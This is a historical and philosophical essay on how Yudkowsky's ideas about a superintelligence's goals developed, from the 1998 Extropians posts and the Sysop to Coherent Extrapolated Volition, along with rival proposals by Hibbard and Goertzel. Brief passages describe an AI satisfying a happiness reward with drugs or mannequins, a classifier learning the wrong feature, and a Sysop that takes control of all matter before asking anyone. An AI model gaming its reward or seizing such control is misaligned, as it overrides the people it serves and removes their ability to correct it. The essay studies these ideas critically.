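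In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would keep them from taking us apart. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. He wrote that the probabilities of these outcomes could vary between 0 and 90 per cent without much affecting his commitment to the Singularity. He was consistent in accepting the risk for himself, but he also accepted it for everyone else, including people who would never have agreed to it.

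Yudkowsky was also in a hurry. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI, and preferably 2005, because he expected nanotechnological weapons capable of destroying humanity at about that time. The AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". He wanted to share the result with as many people as possible, and counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. But as long as he trusted the AI to discover what was right, he had little reason to wait for someone to work out what its goals should be.

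### Sharing one fate

The *Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised in April 2001) included a principle of Globalism, under which wanting greater-than-human intelligence was not enough to make someone a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky gave the example of a woman who believes that the first person to upload will take control of everything and exclude the rest of humanity, and who wants to be that person. He called her a "posthumanist" rather than a Singularitarian, even though she is trying to bring about a Singularity. He compared the distinction to the one between a libertarian, who wants liberty for the whole society, and someone who wants liberty only for himself and might be just as happy as a dictator.

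Globalism did not require altruism. A Singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood" as long as she believed that everyone else could have it too. She could even believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as she accepted that it would exterminate her as well. Yudkowsky made globalism part of the definition partly because he feared that people who wanted godhood only for themselves would take over the word "Singularitarian", and that the public would then rightly call Singularitarians Nazis.

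Den Otter, who had argued with Yudkowsky about forced rescue in 1997, came close to being a posthumanist. In March 2000 he argued on the Extropians list that gradual uploading was the better selfish choice, since he could improve his chances by his own efforts instead of waiting for an AI to decide his future. Yudkowsky replied that the AI was the better choice even for an egoist. He put the chance of success with an AI at between 10 and 70 per cent, and den Otter's chance of winning a contest among uploads at 0.1 per cent at best. Den Otter thought the second figure was far too low, because rational uploads would make deals instead of fighting to the death. He would rather face a thousand equals than one vastly superior Power. He also asked why a machine able to reprogram itself would keep the goals its makers had given it, which Globalism did not explain.

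Under another principle, Apotheosis, Singularitarians hoped that every human being would live forever and grow without limit in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. Yudkowsky also hoped to end poverty, cruelty, old age and stupidity for good, and hoped that even the most selfish transhumanists would enjoy "upgrading everyone else to godhood". This vision is generous but also very Extropian, because it rests on the assumption that endless growth would be good for everybody. It has little to offer people who are content with the minds they have.

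Yudkowsky accepted that Apotheosis might be impossible. He thought superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of us and might break us up for atoms. He wrote that perhaps they would be right to do so and we would agree with them and kill ourselves if we were "enhanced to the point where we understood the issues". This is uncomfortably similar to the 2004 proposal, because both put the judgement of improved people ahead of the judgement of people as they are. In the *Principles*, the improvement is plainly enhancement.

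The enhanced humans in this passage have no real say, because Yudkowsky had already supposed that the superintelligences were right and that anyone who understood the issues would therefore agree. If the enhanced humans had disagreed, he would have had to conclude that they didn't understand the issues yet. In the 2004 text, the AI has to find out what the improved people would decide. The passage is good evidence that Yudkowsky was thinking about the conclusions of enhanced people by 2001, but he did not yet use those conclusions to decide what an AI should do.

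Yudkowsky had described a gentler version of the same choice in *Singularity Analysis*, where superintelligences agree to leave a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that created them. Humans would live on there, each becoming more intelligent until she understood whether human life had meaning. She could then join the superintelligences if it did, or kill herself if it didn't. In this version the person who decides has actually become more intelligent, whereas in the *Principles* her enhanced self is only hypothetical. But Yudkowsky thought such a pact was unlikely.

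Under Solidarity, he argued that the whole species had a stake in the Singularity, whether it wanted one or not. Sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would condemn people now living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to go on living. Stopping the research would also require coercion, which would drive it towards rogue states and terrorists. He even said that if we knew a superintelligence would exterminate us, creating it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. He was guessing at what humanity could accept. Most people would surely have refused, and the *Principles* included no way for them to do so.

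He explained why he trusted greater intelligence over present opinion under another principle, Intelligence. He wrote that a Neanderthal could not have followed today's arguments about morality, and that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He expected that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered. A few years later he made a similar point with Fred the hunter-gatherer.

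### Volition-based Friendliness

By the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was less sure that intelligence would lead to goodness. In the revised *Principles* he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be supremely ethical, but he didn't know whether this would involve anything humans would recognize as kindness. If there turned out to be no objective morality, he would choose Apotheosis as his goal.

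In a later exchange between readers of Yudkowsky's blog, one called Tiiba asked which of his early ideas he had given up. Another reader replied with an argument for abandoning the old view altogether, which he attributed to Yudkowsky. The argument imagines a superintelligence that tries to maximize value, with a gnome at the start of its decision procedure who changes every "maximize" to "minimize". The altered machine is just as clever and knows just as much about right and wrong, but it does the opposite. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence for what changed Yudkowsky's mind. But it does show what was missing from the 1997 argument, since a mind can know what is right and have no wish to do it.

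If so, the programmers have to make the AI care about people. Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a way to do this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute published that June. He divided the problem into three parts. The AI needs to make the right decisions (content), to be able to learn what they are (acquisition), and to want to learn them (structure). He thought structure was the only part unique to Friendly AI, and spent most of the book on it. For content, he adopted a working assumption he called "volition-based Friendliness".

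Under volition-based Friendliness, an AI must not cause anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about these when it sees them happening. It should also try to fulfil people's requests. Yudkowsky liked this approach because it leaves many moral questions to the people they affect. Death, for example, might be wrong only when somebody doesn't want to die. An AI would not have to decide whether life is better than death, because nobody should interfere with a person who chooses life or, "in all probability", with one who chooses death.

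He also wanted the AI to look behind people's stated positions. He imagined a planet where people fight violently over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left, but both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would find out which side really has fewer accidents and have everyone drive there. Fred's problem with the two boxes, which came three years later, has the same structure but involves one person instead of a planet. Yudkowsky admitted that real disputes are rarely this simple. He couldn't think of an interesting one that people argue entirely in these terms, and he supposed that the planet's inhabitants would insist that theirs was a moral issue too.

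Yudkowsky called respect for individual wishes an "interim result" and wanted the AI to be able to correct it. The AI would treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is and improve them by studying the mental processes that all humans use to form moral views. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if every programmer had been wrong about what that was. He no longer relied on the AI to find a moral truth that would bind any mind, but he still expected it to understand morality better than its makers. A person who wanted to stay human was therefore relying on Yudkowsky's prediction that a wiser AI would keep respecting her choice.

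### The Sysop and the people who stay behind

Yudkowsky used the Sysop to illustrate Friendliness at its most powerful. The Sysop would control all the matter in the Solar System, and later in all of human space. He described it as something between a friendly genie and a law of physics. It could grant wishes, and it would make harming someone without permission as impossible as violating the conservation of momentum.

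Suppose a woman asks the Sysop for something. It has to work out what she means, because Yudkowsky considered it a failure of Friendliness to follow the letter of a request but violate its spirit. If the request concerns only her own body, space or property, the Sysop carries it out, even if she wants to become a superintelligence. If it would affect somebody else, the Sysop needs that person's consent. It would refuse to kill her neighbour or to give her more than her share of the Solar System. According to Yudkowsky's glossary, it would also refuse a request to upload and upgrade someone against their will.

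That last rule reversed the exception he had made for Powers in 1997. A refusal now had the same protection as life, and nobody else could override it, not even a worried relative or a majority of the human race. The Sysop would also openly offer uploading to everyone alive. They could upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it.

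Yudkowsky called the people who stayed "pedestrians", a word he had borrowed from someone who wanted to be known as Debbie the Roboteer. In his analogy, pedestrians are slow and walk through the rain while sensible people travel in air-conditioned cars, but they still have rights and "you can't just run them over". He defended their right to stay, though he had little more respect for their choice than More had for people who preferred torpor to transformation. He spoke of an "Old Earth Refuge for the Willfully Human", and thought that people who believed pain was necessary for growth had been living on Earth too long.

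He thought it would be fair to leave Earth to the pedestrians if the fraction of humanity that stayed was at least as large as Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about three millionths, or only about 18,000 people out of six billion. The condition is easy to meet, but if a billion people stayed, they would have to share as much matter as 18,000 of those who left. Most of them would probably not mind, since they would have little use for a six-billionth of the Solar System.

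Nobody could refuse the Sysop itself, however. In Yudkowsky's sequence of events, the AI sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines before it asks anyone whether they want to upload. Afterwards it keeps a presence there, which he hoped would be "utterly unobtrusive". Someone who hated interference might never notice it until he tried to build a laser aimed at another person's house and the laser failed to work. In 2002 Bradbury objected to living under a machine's management at all, so making the Sysop unobtrusive would not have satisfied him.

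Yudkowsky had two reasons for making the Sysop universal. If many AIs each ran their own territory, sooner or later one of them would attack and conquer everyone whose defences were too weak. He compared this to turning over a deck of cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defences were perfect, the rulers of one territory could create trillions of people to torture, and nobody outside could help the victims. He thought a Friendly AI would probably choose the Sysop for these reasons, but said its programmers should not make that choice for it. If the AI found that putting all power in one place was too dangerous, it should allow many independent civilizations.

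### The debt to *Diaspora*

Yudkowsky took much of this picture from *Diaspora*, a novel by the science fiction writer Greg Egan. Most of its humans are uploads, called citizens, who live inside computers called polises. A minority, the "fleshers", remain biological and live on Earth. Yudkowsky thought most of the book was wrong as a forecast, because its characters were still far too human and included no superintelligences. But he quoted one passage that he said had "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity".

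In the passage, a newly created mind in a polis becomes a citizen when it becomes aware of itself, and from then on nobody can intervene in it without its consent. Egan stresses that this protection is more than custom or law, because the designers built it into the deepest level of the polis. A citizen who goes mad may therefore suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too damaged to authorize help or even to choose death. Egan calls this "an inalienable right to madness and suffering", and says it can't be separated from the right to solitude and peace.

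The Sysop applies the same rule to the physical world. Yudkowsky named his source and said how much it had affected him, so this is the strongest grade of evidence. He was less specific about the movement's influence, writing in the *Principles* that Singularitarians had inherited a strong streak of individualism from transhumanism and Extropianism. Volition-based Friendliness is certainly individualist, and it agrees with More's principle of Self-Direction about uploading people by force. But Yudkowsky singled out a novelist as his source for the rule that intervention requires consent, and More would have had trouble reconciling one machine that governs all matter with his principle of an open society.

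In another episode of the novel, citizens offer uploading to the fleshers, people who have chosen to live without it. Two citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, take over robot bodies to warn the fleshers in person that a gamma-ray burst is about to devastate the Earth. They urge the fleshers to upload or take shelter, but many suspect a trick. Yudkowsky called Inoshiro the only truly tragic figure in the book and said it had taken him over a year to work this out.

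A flesher who stays because he doesn't believe the warning has made the same sort of mistake as Fred. He doesn't want to die, and he might well have agreed to upload if he had known the warning was true. The Sysop's rules would still forbid uploading him without permission, although a machine that powerful could probably protect him where he stood. His case is harder to settle under the 2004 proposal, because what he would have chosen with better information matters there.

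Yudkowsky had already noticed that consent is complicated. After quoting Egan's passage, he printed it again with his own questions in brackets. He asked how we define self-awareness and consent, whether the mad citizen had seen his madness coming, and whether he could have authorized help in advance. Advance authorization would solve the problem for anyone who had given it, because the sane citizen would be deciding for the mad one. If a citizen had never thought about it, somebody would have to work out what he would have said. Yudkowsky called such questions the "fine detail" of Friendliness and left them for a Friendly AI to resolve.

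By 2004 Yudkowsky had given the word "volition" a different meaning. Under the Sysop, a person's volition is what she actually asks for or permits, so a "no" is enough to stop an upload. In the 2004 text it is what she would choose under better conditions, and the AI consults the volition of humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky later disowned the earlier work. In a notice on his homepage, which Tiiba quoted, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". *Creating Friendly AI* belongs to the period he disowned, so its explicit rule against uploading people by force does not show that the 2004 proposal contains one.

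## The SL4 mailing list in 2004 and the rival proposals of its members

In May 2003, Yudkowsky defended an early form of the 2004 essay's argument on SL4 against Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wanted governments to regulate AI. When the essay came out, SL4 members questioned it, and Yudkowsky added some of their questions and his replies to the text. Hibbard and Ben Goertzel had their own proposals for what a superintelligent machine should aim at, which help to separate the movement's influence from Yudkowsky's own thinking. If all three men shared an assumption, Yudkowsky may well have got it from their circle, but the circle's influence can't easily explain a choice of his that the other two rejected.

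### Hibbard's plan for human happiness

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and give them their owners' values, namely profit or political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force them to protect everyone else. He also complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines left words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy organization could define them to suit itself.

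Yudkowsky replied within a day, "There is nothing to fight over." He noted that many Americans could not vote a century earlier, and thought later generations would almost certainly regard us as barbarians too. He argued that it would be as unfair for one civilization to impose its morality on the next billion years as for one person to. A Friendly AI therefore had to be capable of moral improvement, and its makers should build it by "a fair, species-representative method". Programmers who accepted that standard would have no reason to compete over whose values the AI got.

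The 2004 text repeats both points. Yudkowsky asks which of our ordinary practices will one day look like segregated buses, and he tells programmers that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. This is evidence of continuity, and it suggests that the proposal's idea of moral growth had a source other than the wish for better brains. Two of his examples of moral growth involve no technology. In his reply to Hibbard he used the extension of the vote, and in the Institute's May 2004 bulletin, which Emerson sent to SL4, he used Gandhi. Someone who sees Gandhi as an ideal, and not merely as a man with strange goals, already shares Gandhi's moral outlook in a less advanced form.

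Hibbard's alternative used reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries things and learns to repeat whatever scores well. In a message to SL4 on 26 May 2003, he proposed that the score should be human happiness, which the machine would learn to recognize in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation, saying that nobody who called for regulation had ever done so. Three days later Hibbard posted a draft requiring any machine that learned and could perform more than about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second to start with human happiness as its only value. He suggested that manufacturers could design powerful chips to stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. He admitted he had no experience of regulation, but argued that if we respect people enough to want a safe Singularity for them, we should also get their consent.

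Yudkowsky answered the same day, in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his next message. He said an AI could satisfy the rule with "euphoride", apparently a drug that makes people euphoric, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the rule would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace humans. Hibbard thought this was absurd, because a machine clever enough to conquer the world could surely tell a person from a mannequin.

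They were still arguing about it in June 2006, when Yudkowsky gave a better explanation. He agreed that the AI could tell them apart, but said the training examples might not determine which of them should count as happy. He cited an army program that was supposed to learn to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because that also fitted the examples. He added that the same reasoning leads to coherent extrapolated volition if we ask how we would have labelled the examples had we known more or thought faster.

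A machine learning problem can therefore motivate "knew more" and "thought faster" without transhumanism. A programmer who worries that she mislabelled some pictures has a reason to ask what a better-informed version of herself would have done. But Yudkowsky wrote this two years after the essay, so it shows that he could defend those two conditions without appealing to enhancement, but not that he first thought of them this way.

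Hibbard's plan does not require anyone to accept enhancement, though he expected some people would. He wrote in 2006 that the AI should keep relearning what humans are like as they evolve, perhaps into superintelligences themselves. Someone who declined enhancement would probably be safe if declining made her happy. But Hibbard also wanted the AI to count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would never kill unhappy people to improve its measure of human happiness. Under that rule, the AI would have a strong motive to extend the life of a woman who wanted to die at ninety, and it would consider her refusal only for its effect on her happiness.

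Hibbard expected democratic politics to protect people who did not augment their intelligence. In an abstract for his talk *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, he warned that artificial minds could reduce "natural humans to second-class citizens" unless an educated public prevented it. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) worried that such machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence in society. Most of the people he argued with saw greater intelligence mainly as something to gain, but he also saw it as a danger to people who didn't get it.

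### The first readers of "Collective Volition"

In a Foresight Institute notice dated June 2004, Yudkowsky described the essay as non-technical. The text on the SL4 wiki was still changing as people read it. In the introduction, Yudkowsky says it should stay current until late June, when he plans "to have an unexpected insight". According to an update beside this, the insight took two days.

Yudkowsky noticed that he had been confusing the initial dynamic with a world people might like to live in afterwards, which he called a Nice Place to Live. His original rules let the AI do more where people agreed more strongly. He now feared that such rules would force people to compromise even about whether to stop compromising, and that humanity might never escape the programmers' first attempt. He moved the rules to the Nice Place to Live, but said some might return to the initial dynamic. He left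 the correction visible to show that he was still working on the problem, and warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

The essay ends with ten questions. Yudkowsky marks four as frequently asked and attributes the other six to Christian Rovner, Samantha Atkins, Philip Sutton and someone called XR7. Rovner, whom the Institute's bulletin had just thanked for eight weeks of volunteer work, asked whether the AI would look for trends in what past and present humans wanted and extend them. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind. Rovner also objected on libertarian grounds that the majority could coerce a minority, and he was still uncomfortable after a long exchange.

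XR7 asked whether Yudkowsky was proposing this because his moral philosophy told him to want whatever everyone else wanted. Yudkowsky replied that such a philosophy would have nowhere to start, since everybody would be waiting to find out what the others wanted. He said he had his own values and would refuse to help people get certain things even if they all wanted them. He called the proposal "just my attempt not to be a jerk". Sutton asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the result. Yudkowsky said the result would have no moral authority and that he would have no duty to change his own mind.

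These questions are a useful record of what worried the essay's first readers, but those readers were insiders. Yudkowsky chose which questions to print, and none came from someone who thought nobody should create a superintelligence.

In June, another volunteer, Michael Roy Ames, asked how the AI related to humanity. He had understood humanity's volition as data that the AI would use to work out what people want. Yudkowsky conceded that his wording was confusing but insisted that the AI was itself an approximation of humanity's decision. He defended starting from decisions instead of wants by citing expected utility theory, which represents a person's preferences by giving each outcome a number and weighting it by its probability. In the theory's original mathematics, one starts with a person's decisions and, if they are consistent enough, infers what the person wants.

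Yudkowsky told Ames that if the design worked, the AI would be "transparent". By switching it on, the programmers would be carrying out humanity's own decision, or something close to it. This clarification also bears on Atkins's complaint that the solution would come from outside humanity. If Yudkowsky was right, the AI would be more like an elaborate way for humanity to make up its mind than a wise outsider. That depends on whether people would accept the approximation as their own decision, though they would not have taken part in making it.

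The essay's title changed within the next two years. In August 2005, Goertzel (2005) called the idea "extrapolated collective volition" in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*. That December, Hibbard (2005) still used the original title in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, though he expanded its initials as "collective extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky was using "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" by June 2006. The surviving text dates its information to May 2004 but uses the new name almost everywhere, so he must have revised the wording later. He missed at least one place, a question about why anyone should "extrapolate a collective volition".

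Yudkowsky does not explain the new name in the essay. Unlike "coherent," "collective" could suggest an ordinary vote. The new title also draws attention to the extrapolation, the part Goertzel later disliked most. The exact phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" may therefore not be Yudkowsky's wording from May 2004, although the essay was clearly about extrapolating volitions from the start.

### Samantha Atkins asks why humanity should not improve itself

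Atkins first agreed that stopping humanity from destroying itself and improving its chances of surviving the Singularity was a wonderful goal. But she argued that even if the AI was called an optimizing process, the solution would still come from outside, and humanity would not have grown able to take care of its own problems. Whether or not the AI acted as a parent, it would be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity could not. She asked, "Why not have humanity itself recursively self-improve?"

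Recursive self-improvement means using each gain in intelligence to make the next one, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Atkins wanted people to do this themselves. She complained that Yudkowsky's plan included too little enhancement, because it gave the machine the growth that transhumanists had wanted for themselves. Her complaint resembles More's warning against treating progress as a gift from superior forces. In 2002, however, she had defended a compassionate superintelligence that might rescue people too mad to agree to a cure, so she did not always object to help from machines.

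Yudkowsky replied that the best solution he could imagine was to make coherent extrapolated volition humanity's Nice Place to Live for a while, to give it "a breathing space to grow up". He allowed that there might be a better way. He answered the charge that the solution came from outside by telling her to assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors "on this one occasion". He argued that because they were human and intended to fix things, humanity would be solving its own problems, if only "on a highly abstract level".

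He was right that people can solve a problem by building a machine. A vaccine isn't an alien gift just because the patient did not invent it. But Atkins had asked for humanity to grow, and a few programmers and donors can't do that on everyone else's behalf. He also does not answer her question of why people couldn't improve themselves first. He could have given the Institute's usual reason, that AI would probably arrive before brain-enhancement technology. In the essay he also warns that other researchers might build a dangerous AI at any time, which would leave people little time to improve themselves.

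The reply shows that he and Atkins agreed that humanity had not yet grown up. They disagreed mostly about the order. She wanted people to grow first so that they could deal with the danger, while he wanted to deal with the danger first so that people would have time to grow.

Atkins's other printed question was about who should set the goal. She suggested that a rare individual or small group might have a better vision than the rest of humanity, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise and smart enough. Yudkowsky answered that extrapolation was supposed to find out what people would decide once they were that wise and smart. He added that the AI could not start from what a wiser person would choose, because it would first need a definition of wisdom. He illustrated the problem with an invented word, saying that we cannot ask how we would define "flongy" if we were flongier.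 He proposed that the AI instead work out how we would define wisdom if we knew more and thought faster, and then what that wiser self would say.

He strongly disliked giving wise people extra votes, because it seemed to him like disenfranchising everyone else. He asked, "What if our best are not good enough?" If they weren't, the AI would have to extrapolate even the best people further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

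Some SL4 members had little confidence in the general public. During the argument with Hibbard in 2003, Atkins had written that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that "There is no divine right of democracy". Hibbard posted these excerpts on his website as evidence of contempt for the public, so he had a reason to pick the harshest passages. But they show that Yudkowsky's decision to include the whole species did not come from faith in ordinary voters. He trusted what people would decide after extrapolation, and in the essay he put off direct voting until people had grown up enough to handle it.

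### Goertzel's principle of growth

Three months before the 2004 text, Goertzel (2004) tried to work out in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* what the world should aim at after a "Transcension", his word for a technological change in the basic nature of life and mind. Unlike the Singularity, a Transcension could happen slowly. He considered an AI dictator, which he called "AI Big Brother", that would keep the peace and stop people from inventing dangerous technologies. But he tentatively preferred an AI that would improve itself under a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth.

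Goertzel built up this principle in three steps. He began with maximizing happiness, but this might produce a universe that was a single wave of ecstasy, with no minds as we know them. So he added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This rules out permanent, unchanging bliss, but Goertzel saw that maximizing happiness and growth would still be bad for humans, who are far from maximally happy and, he wrote, are "basically begging to be transcended". He then added choice, so that beings could decide their own destiny, even if they chose unhappiness or stagnation.

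The three values can conflict, so the AI would have to weigh them, and choice would not always win. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel's principle favors the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth overall. Suppose a man wants to keep farming in the ordinary way, and a growing superintelligence wants his land. The farmer may choose stagnation as long as nobody else needs what he has, but in a conflict he will nearly always lose, because the superintelligence can grow so much more. He would be much better off under the Sysop of 2001, which required his consent before anyone touched his property.

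Goertzel said that reason alone could not select the highest principle. In his essay, he discussed only values that were friendly to the Transcension, though he acknowledged that most other value systems would probably condemn it. Yudkowsky could not set those other value systems aside as easily, because his AI had to extrapolate the volition of everyone, including the people who held them.

### Hibbard and Goertzel respond to the volition theory

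In December 2005, Hibbard called the theory an improvement on the earlier guidelines but still thought the Institute was ignoring politics. He doubted that it could build true AI before Google, IBM or the Defense Department. If it did, he expected the government to seize the project. He recalled the case of George Davida, a professor whose work on encryption the American government had suppressed after he applied for a patent in 1977. He also saw that if the AI found that humanity's volitions didn't agree and safely shut itself down, somebody else could still build a worse one.

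That last point is hard to answer, but Hibbard was less convincing about the theory itself. He argued that extrapolation is simply prediction, which any intelligent machine needs, and that once this confusion was cleared up, Yudkowsky's plan was much like his own. But Hibbard's AI would predict how its actions would affect people's happiness, while Yudkowsky's would predict what people would decide under conditions that may never exist, and use that prediction to set its goal. Hibbard also objected that the theory assumed a "final" state of human history, whereas he wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting. Yudkowsky does write about final outcomes in places, but he meant the initial dynamic to be replaceable and wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity was still undecided.

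Goertzel had raised a different problem that August. If minds that keep learning tend to end up with one of a few outlooks, and the outlook a person reaches depends on her surroundings, then an extrapolator would have to choose which surroundings to imagine. He didn't trust an average over all of them. Yudkowsky had suggested that a Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but Goertzel thought the matter was too subtle for a yes-or-no answer.

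He proposed that humanity build an extrapolator, study its results together, and then build another to extrapolate the volition of people who had learned from the first. They would repeat this until successive results roughly agreed. He liked the idea because living people would take part in deciding their own fate, which answers much of Atkins's objection. But he thought an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI, and said he was offering the scheme mainly for amusement.

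By 2010 Goertzel had an alternative that he thought people might really build. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) starts from Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve out of hatred but hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Goertzel changed the story so that Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and hopes to become a being who feels no lust. By the same reasoning, marrying Susie is not part of Fred's volition. Goertzel thought most people would be very wary of a machine that reasoned about them like this.

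The example shows that the method can discount love as easily as hatred if the person disowns both. It is less damaging to the plan as a whole, because Yudkowsky's AI acts on strong agreement across humanity, and humanity is unlikely to have a strong view about Fred's marriage. Goertzel's deeper objection was that growing past one's own illusions is part of being human. If an AI works out where Fred's growth will end and shapes the world accordingly, Fred loses the chance to find out about Susie for himself.

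Goertzel used "volition" to mean roughly what a person actually chooses. His AI would look for a set of goals and beliefs that was consistent, simple, well supported by evidence and, on average, close to the sets that people already hold. Because it considered evidence, the AI would still correct some mistakes. It would favour the belief that Fred's diamond is in box B, for example, but Goertzel did not want facts to override people's preferences every time. He also had a technical reason to stay close to people's present views. When he had used a reasoning program to repair inconsistent beliefs one by one, the resulting beliefs were sometimes very different from the original ones, even though a more similar consistent set existed.

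Goertzel's plan would count a person's actual refusal of enhancement, not what she would say if she were smarter. She would not have a veto, since an average can go against her. Goertzel acknowledged that his AI would probably inherit more of humanity's faults than Yudkowsky's AI would.

| Proposal | What the AI aims at | Is enhancement written in? | Someone who declines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human happiness under regulation (2003) | long-term human happiness | no | is protected if refusing makes her happy, and by voters |
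| Voluntary Joyous Growth (2004) | happiness, growth and choice | yes, as growth | may refuse, but loses if she stands in the way of more growth and happiness |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | what improved versions of people would agree in deciding | in the model of people, not as a goal for them | depends on what extrapolated humanity decides |
| Coherent aggregated volition (2010) | goals and beliefs close to those people hold now | no | has her present wish counted, but others can outweigh it |

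### What the rivals shared and what was Yudkowsky's own

All three men expected machines to surpass us, and none of them thought humanity should stay as it was. Goertzel made growth a goal, Hibbard hoped his AI would speed up the evolution of human values, and Yudkowsky wanted to give people time to grow up. Similar assumptions were still common ground years later. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, reports that Goertzel had agreed with him that technology can enhance humans and that involuntary death is bad, a wording that leaves room for people who do not want to live forever.

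Only Yudkowsky refused to tell the AI what a good future consists of. Hibbard chose happiness, and Goertzel chose growth along with happiness and choice. A person who wants an ordinary and sometimes unhappy life could object to either. Judged by its stated goal, Yudkowsky's 2004 text is therefore less committed to enhancement than the plan Goertzel had published three months earlier. Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard wanted to represent everyone, but through elections and regulators.

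The extrapolation was also Yudkowsky's own idea, and it reintroduces a form of enhancement. Hibbard's AI would respond to how happy people actually are, and Goertzel's later one to what they currently want and believe. Only Yudkowsky's would take its instructions from extrapolated versions of people, who know more and think faster than anyone alive. Goertzel wrote his 2010 plan in answer to Yudkowsky's, so it isn't evidence of what others in the circle would have proposed in 2004 without him. But it does show that a committed transhumanist could want humanity to grow and still prefer an AI guided by people as they are.

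## How far the extrapolation procedure assumes enhancement

Only one of the four improvements in Yudkowsky's 2004 text, "thought faster", includes enhancement in its definition, and even there the AI enhances a model of the person, not the person. The other three describe ways people already improve, by learning things, living up to their ideals and growing up among others. Philosophers were defining a person's good by what an improved version of that person would want long before the Extropian movement began. The difficulty arises when the improved version is far more capable than the person it represents, and that person doesn't want to be more capable.

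### The four improvements one by one

The AI begins with what it knows about a person, which may be a complete readout of her brain or only a rough model of her mind. It changes the model and works out what the changed person would choose. Yudkowsky called the middle step "something complicated" and did not say how to program it, so his examples are the best guide to what each improvement does.

For "knew more", the AI keeps Fred's goal of getting the diamond and corrects his belief about which box it is in. This doesn't require enhancing Fred, since a friend could get the same result by telling him. Yudkowsky also considered a more stubborn Fred, who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky called the volition of this second Fred "muddled", meaning that it contradicts itself.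 Correcting a belief gives a clear answer only if the person cares whether the belief is true.

The AI treats a person's reasoning similarly. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The AI keeps her goal and her way of thinking, and gives its model of her the extra week. But Yudkowsky then "arbitrarily" declared that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter, including straightforward changes that let a person's existing thought processes use more computing power or neurons. An extra week lets her find only what she could have found anyway, but extra neurons might let her understand things she could never have understood in any amount of time, which is enhancement in the Extropians' sense. The word "straightforward" limits this a little, because it suggests that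 the AI should expand her own way of thinking rather than replace it with a better one.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, no longer mentions neurons. In that version, people think as fast as the AI so that they can "consider all the arguments". They also know everything the AI knows, which is surely more than a human brain could hold, so even "knew more" goes beyond ordinary learning.

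For the third improvement, the AI looks at people's wishes about their own character. In an example that Goertzel later adapted, Fred plans to murder Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky's AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation of his hatred. It also predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger, even after he learns that there are no celestial beings of pure energy for him to become. So it reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, and the changed Fred is horrified by his plan.

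Fred himself sets the standard for this change, and the example doesn't depend on technology, because people already get over hatreds through therapy, religion or the passing of time. But Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified themselves, we would regard Fred's regret after losing his hatred much as we regard his regret over box A. The comparison comes easily to someone who expects people to edit their own emotions, but other readers may think that learning a fact is nothing like becoming a different sort of person.

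For the fourth improvement, the AI models how people influence one another as they develop, so that the resulting opinion is one formed in company. People need no enhancement to grow up together like this. Yudkowsky hoped to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He thought extrapolated humanity might judge other influences not worth including, such as searching out the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

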